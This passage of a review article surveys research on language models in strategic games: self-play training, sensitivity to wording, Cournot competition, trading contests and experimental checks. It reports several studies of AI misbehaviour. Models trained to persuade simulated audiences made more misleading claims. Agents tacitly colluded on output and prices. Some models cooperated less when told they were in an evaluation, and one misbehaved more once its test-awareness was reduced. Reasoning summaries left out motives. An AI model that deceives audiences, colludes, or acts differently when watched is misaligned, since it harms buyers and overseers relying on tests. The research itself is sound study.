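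Results against an outside opponent are more informative. Across six games, three of them absent from training, the self-play model won 59.5% of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 18.7% before training. The starting point was very low. Before training, the model won less often at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player choosing moves at random, so it was probably losing many games through invalid answers. The version that the model's developer had trained to follow instructions won 57.6% of the time, so self-play brought the model to about the level that conventional training had already reached.

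### Which opponents teach the most?

Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, compared training opponents by having Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, play six games against a random player, itself, or a search program set to different strengths. For each move in each position, they calculated how often the player who made it went on to win. They trained the model to prefer moves that won at least half the time, a method they call SCO-PAL.

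Self-play improved the model the most. Its average win rate against four outside opponents rose from 32% to 50%, and its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 28% to 55%. But against the search program at full strength, its win rate rose only from 6% to 11%, and it still won no games of Connect Four or Nim.

The researchers think self-play worked best because it produced the widest variety of moves and the most even balance of good and bad ones. A strong opponent beat the model so often that there were few winning moves to learn from, while games against a very weak one were repetitive. To test whether the amount of data mattered, they duplicated examples from games against a weak version of the search program, which made the results worse. But duplicating examples can't add variety, so the test doesn't show whether playing more games against that opponent would have helped.

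The model also improved by imitating good moves from games between two copies of the search program. Adding self-play afterwards raised its win rate against the full-strength program by another 2.4 percentage points. Imitation helped less when the program was much stronger than the model, perhaps because the program's play was too different from the model's own for it to learn from.

A second round of self-play training improved the model, but a third made it slightly worse, which Zhang, Rong and colleagues attribute to the model settling into a narrower range of strategies. The training did no obvious damage elsewhere but brought no general improvement, as the model scored 70.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before training and 70.7% after.

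The model also did better against a random player on three unfamiliar games, with its average win rate rising from 65% to 73%. Nearly all of this gain came from the prisoner's dilemma, where its win rate rose from 37% to 60%. This game has the same structure as the earlier example of the two shops, where "defecting" means choosing the low price and "cooperating" means choosing the high one. Defecting against a cooperative partner counts as a win here, even though the game is general-sum.

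If each game lasted one round and the random player cooperated half the time, a 37% win rate would mean that the model defected about a quarter of the time, and a 60% win rate would mean that it defected about 70% of the time. The apparent improvement in strategic reasoning may therefore be a greater willingness to defect, which would be undesirable in a partner.

### Does playing games improve mathematics?

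SPIRAL attracted attention because its models also improved on math and science tests unrelated to the games. The table gives the average score on eight tests. For the middle column, Liu and colleagues trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
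| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three gained 8 to 10.5 points. They are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. The other two, which had already received further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Octothinker is derived from Llama, so the difference isn't simply between Qwen and Llama.

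Large gains in base models are easy to misread, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but fail to approach it properly. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that gained most from SPIRAL, alongside a version trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. On 120 competition problems, making the base model begin its answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement from that training.

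Models sometimes score poorly just because their answers aren't in the required format. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a base model scored only 13% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, largely for this reason. SPIRAL's 4B model already scored 73% on the same test, so formatting can't have been such a large problem there.

Still, training on Kuhn poker alone raised that model's average to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games did. Kuhn poker has only three cards, so it seems more likely to teach a model to work through problems step by step, using knowledge it already has, than to teach it much mathematics.

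SPIRAL's analysis of the model's reasoning fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 labelled the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, but it calculated expected values in 78% of games and only 28% of solutions. Case-by-case reasoning could have carried over from the games, but the same labels would appear if training led the model to write more careful answers everywhere.

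*Stratagem* (2026), which introduces a competing method, found much less improvement from SPIRAL. On AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, it reports 45% for SPIRAL and 50% for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while SPIRAL's own paper reports a rise from 42% to 62%. The five-point drop is only two problems, so it is weak evidence that SPIRAL did harm, but the gap between the two papers' reported changes is much larger, at 25 points.

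### Training for teamwork as well as rivalry

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained in reasoning, and trained it further by having it play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Like SPIRAL, MARSHAL compares each player's results only with other results from the same seat. It also credits each turn only with the rewards that come after it, which helps in games such as Hanabi that award points during play.

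The researchers then tested the model on a harder variant of each game. Its normalised score improved by up to 28.7% on Leduc hold'em and 22.9% on a larger version of Hanabi. In poker, the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, which does not exploit predictable bluffing.

Yuan and colleagues also put the trained model into systems where several copies debate or work together on a problem. These systems scored 3.5 points higher on average over all tests than they did with the untrained model. The gains reached 7.6 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and 10 points, or three problems, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 mathematics competition problems.

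When the model worked alone, its average score over seven tests rose from 60.7 to 62.8 after training. Most of that gain came from AQUA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, where its score rose from 39.8% to 52.0%. Without AQUA, the average gain is about 0.4 points. The untrained model scored 80.7% on AQUA as part of a debating system, so its low score when working alone was probably due more to how it gave its answers than to its mathematical ability.

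The single-game results also cast doubt on whether competition is essential. A model that played only Hanabi, a cooperative game, gained 1.3 points on average when working alone, compared with 0.6 for a model trained only on Kuhn poker and 2.8 for one trained only on tic-tac-toe. These differences are small, and they don't suggest that competitive games teach a model more than cooperative ones.

### Is the opponent needed at all?

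A model can easily learn all it can from SPIRAL's three games, so Li, Zhang and colleagues had language models write more for GAMESMITH. One model designs a game and another programs it, but neither can change the code that decides the rewards or keeps information hidden. A third model programs the same game independently from the written rules, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever give different results. This produced 26 new games. Adding SPIRAL's original three and varying the rules, board sizes and notation brought the total to 336 variants.

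With so many variants, the model plays each one too rarely for a separate running average to be reliable. GAMESMITH therefore combines two estimates of what a seat should expect:

$$b = \frac{K \bar{y} + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa} .$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average result for that seat in the $K$ other games of the same kind in the current batch, and $m$ is a prediction based on the rules and board size, learned from earlier batches. The number $\kappa$ sets the prediction's weight. With $K = \kappa = 4$, as in the main experiments, an average of +0.5 and a prediction of +0.1 give a baseline of +0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position already was.

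The model is first trained to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that played the games against itself. It then trains by playing against copies of itself. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests. The middle three columns show the results of imitating Qwen3-32B on different material, with equal amounts of text.

| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | GAMESMITH games | GAMESMITH, then self-play |
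|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating a larger model, which adds 4.8 to 17 points, while self-play adds only 0.3 to 2.8. After training on the larger model's moves without its written reasoning, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 28.8, far worse than before training. The gains from imitation came from the larger model's reasoning rather than its choice of moves.

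Training on games worked slightly better than training on ordinary problems for three models and clearly worse for Mistral. Increasing the variety from four types of game to 23, with the number of recorded games held fixed, raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5.

Self-play might still have an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, but this experiment doesn't compare them. Annotated problems can provide an automatic reward after the imitation stage because their answers are known, though Li, Zhang and colleagues write that these problems have no further use. Training the same imitation-stage model on them with that reward would show whether playing an opponent adds anything.

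Other studies found transfer without an opponent that learns. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of hard mathematics problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text versions of puzzles, arcade games and similar tasks. The model reached 63.5% on a separate collection of reasoning problems, ahead of versions trained on code or with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. The game training didn't use self-play either.

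SPIRAL provides the best evidence that the opponent matters, because self-play improved reasoning more than playing the same games against fixed opponents. But early in training, the model won none of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. When a model loses nearly every game, the baseline is close to −1 and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Self-play may have helped mainly by keeping the difficulty suited to the model's level, which a well-chosen set of puzzles could also do.

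### Training to win customers, votes and attention

A model competing for customers can win by misleading them, unlike in chess, where the rules determine the winner. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies the effects of training models to win people over. It used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

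For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, and a majority vote decided the winner. In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. In the other method, it also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. As in self-play, the model competed against itself, and training shifted its weights towards the winning messages.

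GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false or misleading claims. The table covers the second training method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
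| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to be truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the election messages also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

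The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger and more consistent than it was. The 188.6% increase in disinformation is for Qwen on social media, where the count rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, the abstract pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

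Deception can't explain most of Llama's gain in the sales task. Its win rate was 5.9 points above even, while the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, deception would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. By the same calculation, it could account for up to two fifths of Qwen's gain on social media. As a checker, GPT-4o may have missed milder exaggeration, although it agreed with human checkers on 18 of 20 sales pitches.

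The simulated customers chose between pitches without seeing the original product description, so an invented detail could help a pitch but never hurt it. El and Zou point out that real people might recognise false claims and punish them. They tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), very close to the simulated result. This shows that the sales training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that people favoured the misleading ones. El and Zou did not repeat the test for elections or social media.

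The researchers repeated the training with a simulated audience described by facts such as age, education and income instead of by biographies. The models again learned to win. On average across both models and both training methods, misleading sales pitches increased by 18% and populist language by 19%, but election disinformation did not change.

All of these comparisons are with the untrained model, so some of the increase could come from the extra training itself rather than from competition. Training the same models on randomly picked messages, instead of the ones the audience preferred, would separate the two effects.

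## How much do the results depend on wording, and do they carry beyond the game?

Renaming the moves in a game can make a model treat a rival quite differently, even without extra training. A player who cared only about payoffs would ignore the new names. If a model responds to them, its behavior in an experiment is a poor guide to what it would do in a real market, where the same choice is described in different words.

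### One game under several names

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting corresponds to setting the low price in the example of the two shops.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had their older open models play 50 rounds of this game without written reasoning, and disguised the game a little more at each step. The table gives the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated against a copy of itself.

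| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game no longer named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled as well | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. With neutral names, their cooperation fell to about half or less. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, it ranged from 0% to 39%. The smallest model instead defected when it was told the name of the game and cooperated much more often when it wasn't. Neither pattern seems to be a response to the payoffs.

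The researchers also estimated, at each layer of the smallest model, which move it would choose if processing stopped there. The early layers favoured defecting. Later layers swung to a 95% probability of cooperating, then the last layer lowered it to 39%. This late swing appeared in every version that used the words Cooperate and Defect and disappeared with Circle and Square, which is good evidence that the words caused it.

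The paper's claim that the size of the final correction tracks how much different models cooperate is weaker. It treats Llama-3-70B as fully cooperative when the model reasons step by step, but by the paper's definition, the model's score in that condition means it almost always defected. Asking it to reason first was enough to turn constant cooperation into almost constant defection.

Several studies find that models cooperate more when a game is presented as a story than when they see only the payoffs. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models given only the payoffs for 490 prisoner's dilemmas defected 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story also pushed them towards self-interested play. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares two stories with identical payoffs across three models and four games. Cooperation was 31 percentage points higher when the story was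 about sharing with friends than when it was about business. However, the study reconstructed these rates from earlier publications and ran no new games.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, is a partial exception. Presenting the game as a community project left Llama-3.3-70B's contributions almost unchanged, at 94% of the maximum, but cut the share of free riders for OpenAI's o1-mini from 69% to 46%. The paper concludes that the story did not significantly alter the core behaviour. Llama did remain far more cooperative than o1-mini, but the drop in o1-mini's free-riding is large. Rewording a game may therefore change how often models behave a certain way without changing how they rank against each other.

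The size of the payoffs can affect the results, even though multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the best strategy unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varied the scale, the language and the model, and argues that a cooperation rate from a single payoff table may be an artefact of its scale. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) makes a similar argument after testing three framings of one payoff table and several ways of presenting the record of past rounds.

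Newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) placed models on a fictional platform where each instance earns credits for tasks, pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give another instance 10,000 credits when the prompt called that instance its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called it a "fork". Both prompts otherwise described the instance identically, as a copy with the whole conversation up to that point.

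### A Cournot market

In Cournot competition, named after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms choose quantities instead of prices, as in the earlier market with two goods. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two Gemini agents play such a game over ten rounds. If the agents produce $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first earns

$$\pi_1 = x_1\,(15 - x_1 - x_2) .$$

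We can read the term in brackets as the price, with production costing nothing. The first agent's best response is to produce $(15 - x_2)/2$, so the agents are at equilibrium when each produces 5.

| | A's output | B's output | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Highest joint profit | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| A's best response to 3.75 | 5.625 | 3.75 | 31.6 | 21.1 |

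Both agents began with an output of 5. In the second round, one cut its output to 4, which lowered its own profit from 25 to 24 and raised its rival's to 30. The rival then cut to 4 as well, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75. For buyers, this is tacit collusion, because the price rises from 5 to 7.5.

The researchers then forced one agent to produce 5.625. The other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 when the first cut back to 2.5. This response is much stronger than the one-cent reactions of the GPT-4 sellers in the pricing experiments, but it comes from a single illustrated run.

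Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they know that play is repeated and the game is not zero-sum, and that fairness is central to their reasoning. To measure cooperation, they assume that an agent maximises its own profit plus $\theta$ times its rival's. In the simplest version of their model, an agent's output implies

$$\theta_1 = \frac{15 - 2x_1 - x_2}{x_2} .$$

An agent that produces 4 when its rival produces 5 has a $\theta$ of 0.4. When both produce 3.75, each has a $\theta$ of 1, as if it valued its rival's profit as much as its own. But near the end of the game, one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best response to 4.5, which gives a $\theta$ of zero. Holding back in the last round can't keep a rival cooperating, but an agent that cared about fairness would still have a reason to do it, so the ending fits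 self-interest better.

The paper's second game shows how much a prompt can contribute. Two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total, and each gets a share in proportion to its bid. At equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. The agents did learn to bid low, but the prompt had told them that lower bids would help everyone, that a low bid could signal cooperation, and that they should punish exploitation with a high bid. The experiment therefore shows that the model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that it would think of one without such prompting.

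The agents moved to the equilibrium when told to maximise only the current round's profit. When simply told to maximise total profit over all rounds, they changed their choices slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. The effect of wording was similarly unpredictable in the pricing markets, where an instruction not to collude lowered prices in one study and raised them in another.

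### Do developers' models have lasting styles?

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models from different companies in tournaments based on natural selection. The population starts with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic programs and two language models. One of the programs, Tit for Tat, begins by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. Every player meets every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and successful strategies get more copies in the next of five phases. If a strategy has $N$ copies and an average score of $F$ per move, its provisional number of copies in the next phase is

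$$N' = N\left(\frac{F}{\bar F}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\bar F$ is the average over strategies. A strategy that scores 10% above average therefore grows by about 21% before rounding.

After every round, a match ends with a probability of 10%, 25% or 75%, depending on the tournament, and the prompt includes this figure. The chance of another round is therefore 90%, 75% or 25%. This chance works like the discount factor in the pricing markets, and cooperation can last only if it is at least $(5-3)/(5-1) = 0.5$, so the 25% setting falls below the threshold.

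The table shows the share of moves on which each company's models cooperated. The older models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones are GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63% | 81% |
| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% |
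| Newer models, 10%, with a random player re-added each phase | 84% | 87% |
| Newer models, 10%, with Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 96% |

When matches were likely to end immediately, Gemini defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out by the third phase. In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated on 96% of moves and was the most forgiving. It cooperated again 63% of the time after its opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini.

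Payne and Alloui-Cros describe these differences as distinctive and persistent "strategic fingerprints". OpenAI's model cooperated more than Gemini in all seven tournaments, but the size of the gap did not persist. In the two comparable settings, the newer Gemini cooperated 22 and 30 points more than the older one, but differed from GPT-4o mini by only 2 and 10. Two models per company are too few to separate a company's style from the behavior of a particular model. Each tournament also ran only once, so the final populations could partly reflect luck, although the contrast between 2% and 96% is far too large to be explained that way.

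In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play short repeated games against each other, simple human-like strategies and real people. The models did particularly well in games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in those that require coordination. The original 2023 version used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

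Newer models have superseded all of these, so the results don't show how their developers' current models behave. Perrault and Wilder's study partly updates them by testing newer models in a different game, and it also found large differences between models. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for almost any other instance as highly as credits for itself, and usually accepted its own shutdown to keep the other running. GPT-5.6 Sol was that generous mainly towards its "continuation". GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, behaved much like Sol.

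A single company style doesn't easily explain Fable's generosity, because the closely related Fable 5 proposed price cartels in the vending-machine contests. The models were told in the platform prompt that there was no correct answer, but in the vending-machine prompt they were told to maximise a bank balance. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have very fixed dispositions of this kind and that framing can change their behaviour dramatically.

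### Does the written reasoning explain the move?

Payne and Alloui-Cros collected 31,949 written rationales, one for each move by a language model, and had two other models classify a tenth of them. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last more often than OpenAI's model did, which fits its greater sensitivity to the chance of ending. (The paper's tables disagree on the rate for Gemini, with one giving about 95% and another working out at about 70%.)

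They argue that the rationales are part of how the models decide. Their most interesting evidence comes from the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, where Gemini once miscalculated the expected match length as 4 rounds instead of 1.33 and cooperated. It was the only rationale in the classified sample for that tournament in which Gemini mentioned match length and still cooperated. The error may have caused the move, but a model already inclined to cooperate could also have produced a number that justified it. Inserting the wrong figure into other rationales and asking for the move again would distinguish between these explanations, much as Fish and colleagues inserted sentences about price wars into their agents' notes.

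*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) came closer to that test with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of 30 rounds against five simple opponents. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers paused it and measured how likely it was to name each type of opponent and to choose each move.

The model's preferred move typically settled 98% of the way through its reasoning, but it should be settled from the start if the reasoning only justified a choice already made. The model's belief about its opponent settled earlier, 29% of the way through against a player who always defects and 88% against Tit for Tat, and changes in belief tended to come before changes in the preferred move. Removing a sentence could also change the model's predictions for later sentences.

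More reasoning did not always help. In 95% of the cases where the model finished a round against Tit for Tat with the wrong idea of its opponent, it had held the right one earlier. The difficulty was partly unavoidable, because the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, Tit for Tat looks exactly like a player who always defects. The model then kept defecting, although returning to cooperation would have improved its score.

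A correct belief about the opponent isn't always necessary for choosing well either. Against an opponent who chose at random, the model named the right type only 26% of the time but still put an average probability of 87% on the best move, because defecting is the safe choice when nothing else is known.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found a much looser link between belief and action. They trained simple classifiers to read beliefs about an opponent from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, then compared these internal beliefs with those the models stated when asked. The internal beliefs were more accurate in four of five tests. In repeated matrix games, a best response to the model's internal beliefs would have earned more than its actual play in about 95% of games.

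That 95% counts any improvement, however small, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play earned only 34% of the difference between choosing at random and playing perfectly, even though its internal beliefs were accurate enough for nearly perfect play. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the internal beliefs into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot but did not reliably improve.

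The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement with Das and Dube. In Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games, the model had to answer with only a single letter, so it could not reason in writing from a belief to a move. Written reasoning seems to help models act on their beliefs, but it does not always work. Foster's models calculated the right mixture and then argued for a single action.

Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out the motive for a decision. When Perrault and Wilder told models that future partners would see their decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became more generous in several ways. GLM's full reasoning is visible, and most of its change came in replies that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. Sol's summaries understated several such changes and left some out almost completely.

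### Do models play differently when they know it is a test?

In the same study, Perrault and Wilder told models in one condition that they were in an evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative, and Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour copies of itself over other models. But in the same prompt, they also told the models that the evaluation would run many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. The models may have been responding to this new goal, so the result is weak evidence of how awareness of being tested affects them.

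*HarvestBench* (2026) has a cleaner comparison, in a farming game that tests whether agents will accept a loss to avoid killing animals. In 30 runs, the researchers added only a statement that the agent was being evaluated and its actions recorded. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of killing animals fell from 19% to 10%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's did not change significantly. The game has no rival, so it can't show whether an agent would also be less willing to lie to a competitor or join a cartel.

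Another approach is to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to remark that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. Models may therefore behave well in tests partly because they recognize that they are being tested.

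Researchers can't rule this out by searching the reasoning for words such as "test" or "simulation". Even when Perrault and Wilder told the models that they were in an evaluation, GLM mentioned it in only 46% of replies and Fable in 29%. Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 replies across all conditions. The number of remarks about simulation in the vending-machine runs is likewise only a lower bound on how often the models suspected one. A better experiment would run those contests with and without one added sentence saying that the customers are simulated, and keep the goal the same.

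### Contests with real money

Real trading puts money at stake, but the result of a single contest depends heavily on luck. In Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1, six models each received $10,000 to trade in financial markets. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as testing whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. The first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances.

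| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

The contest is zero-sum in rank but not in money, since the models traded with the wider market and together lost $17,700 of their $60,000. They had little chance to outwit each other, so the contest tests trading much more than reasoning about a rival.

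Qwen's win is weak evidence that it was the best trader. Its balance was about 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the six, and the luckiest of six equally skilled traders would typically finish about 1.3 above if their results followed a bell curve. The order also changed during the contest. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 ahead, but it finished with a profit of $489.

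A second round ended in December 2025 with a different ranking. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reported that Grok 4.20 came first, with an average gain of 12%, and GPT-5.1 came second. Models from the same two companies had finished in the last two places a month earlier. The models could have improved, or the difference could be due to luck.

Grok 4.20 also made money in all four of the round's competitions, but this could be luck. A trader with an even chance of profit in each would do so one time in 16, and with several entrants it's not surprising if one does. The four results were also not independent if the competitions ran during the same two weeks, since a rising market would help in all of them.

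Longer contests and many accounts per model with different starting dates would help. Even then, a good trader may not be a good poker player or negotiator. GENSTRAT's rankings predicted results in new games, but none of those games involved real money.

### Checks for a careful experiment

1. Rename the moves and change the story while keeping the payoffs. Three models that always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma stopped doing so when the moves became Circle and Square.
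2. Leave the strategy being tested out of the prompt. The agents in the resource game had instructions to bid low and punish exploitation.
3. Run each condition many times. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the order in Alpha Arena changed within a month.
4. Test several models from each company before describing a company's style. A new version of Gemini changed its cooperation rate more than switching to OpenAI's model would have.
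5. Edit the written reasoning and see whether the move changes. Without this step, nobody can tell whether Gemini's mistaken match length caused it to cooperate.
6. When telling a model that it is being tested, change nothing else. Perrault and Wilder's prompt also gave the models a new measure of success.
7. Treat silence about being tested as uninformative. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never mentioned an evaluation, even after being told about it.
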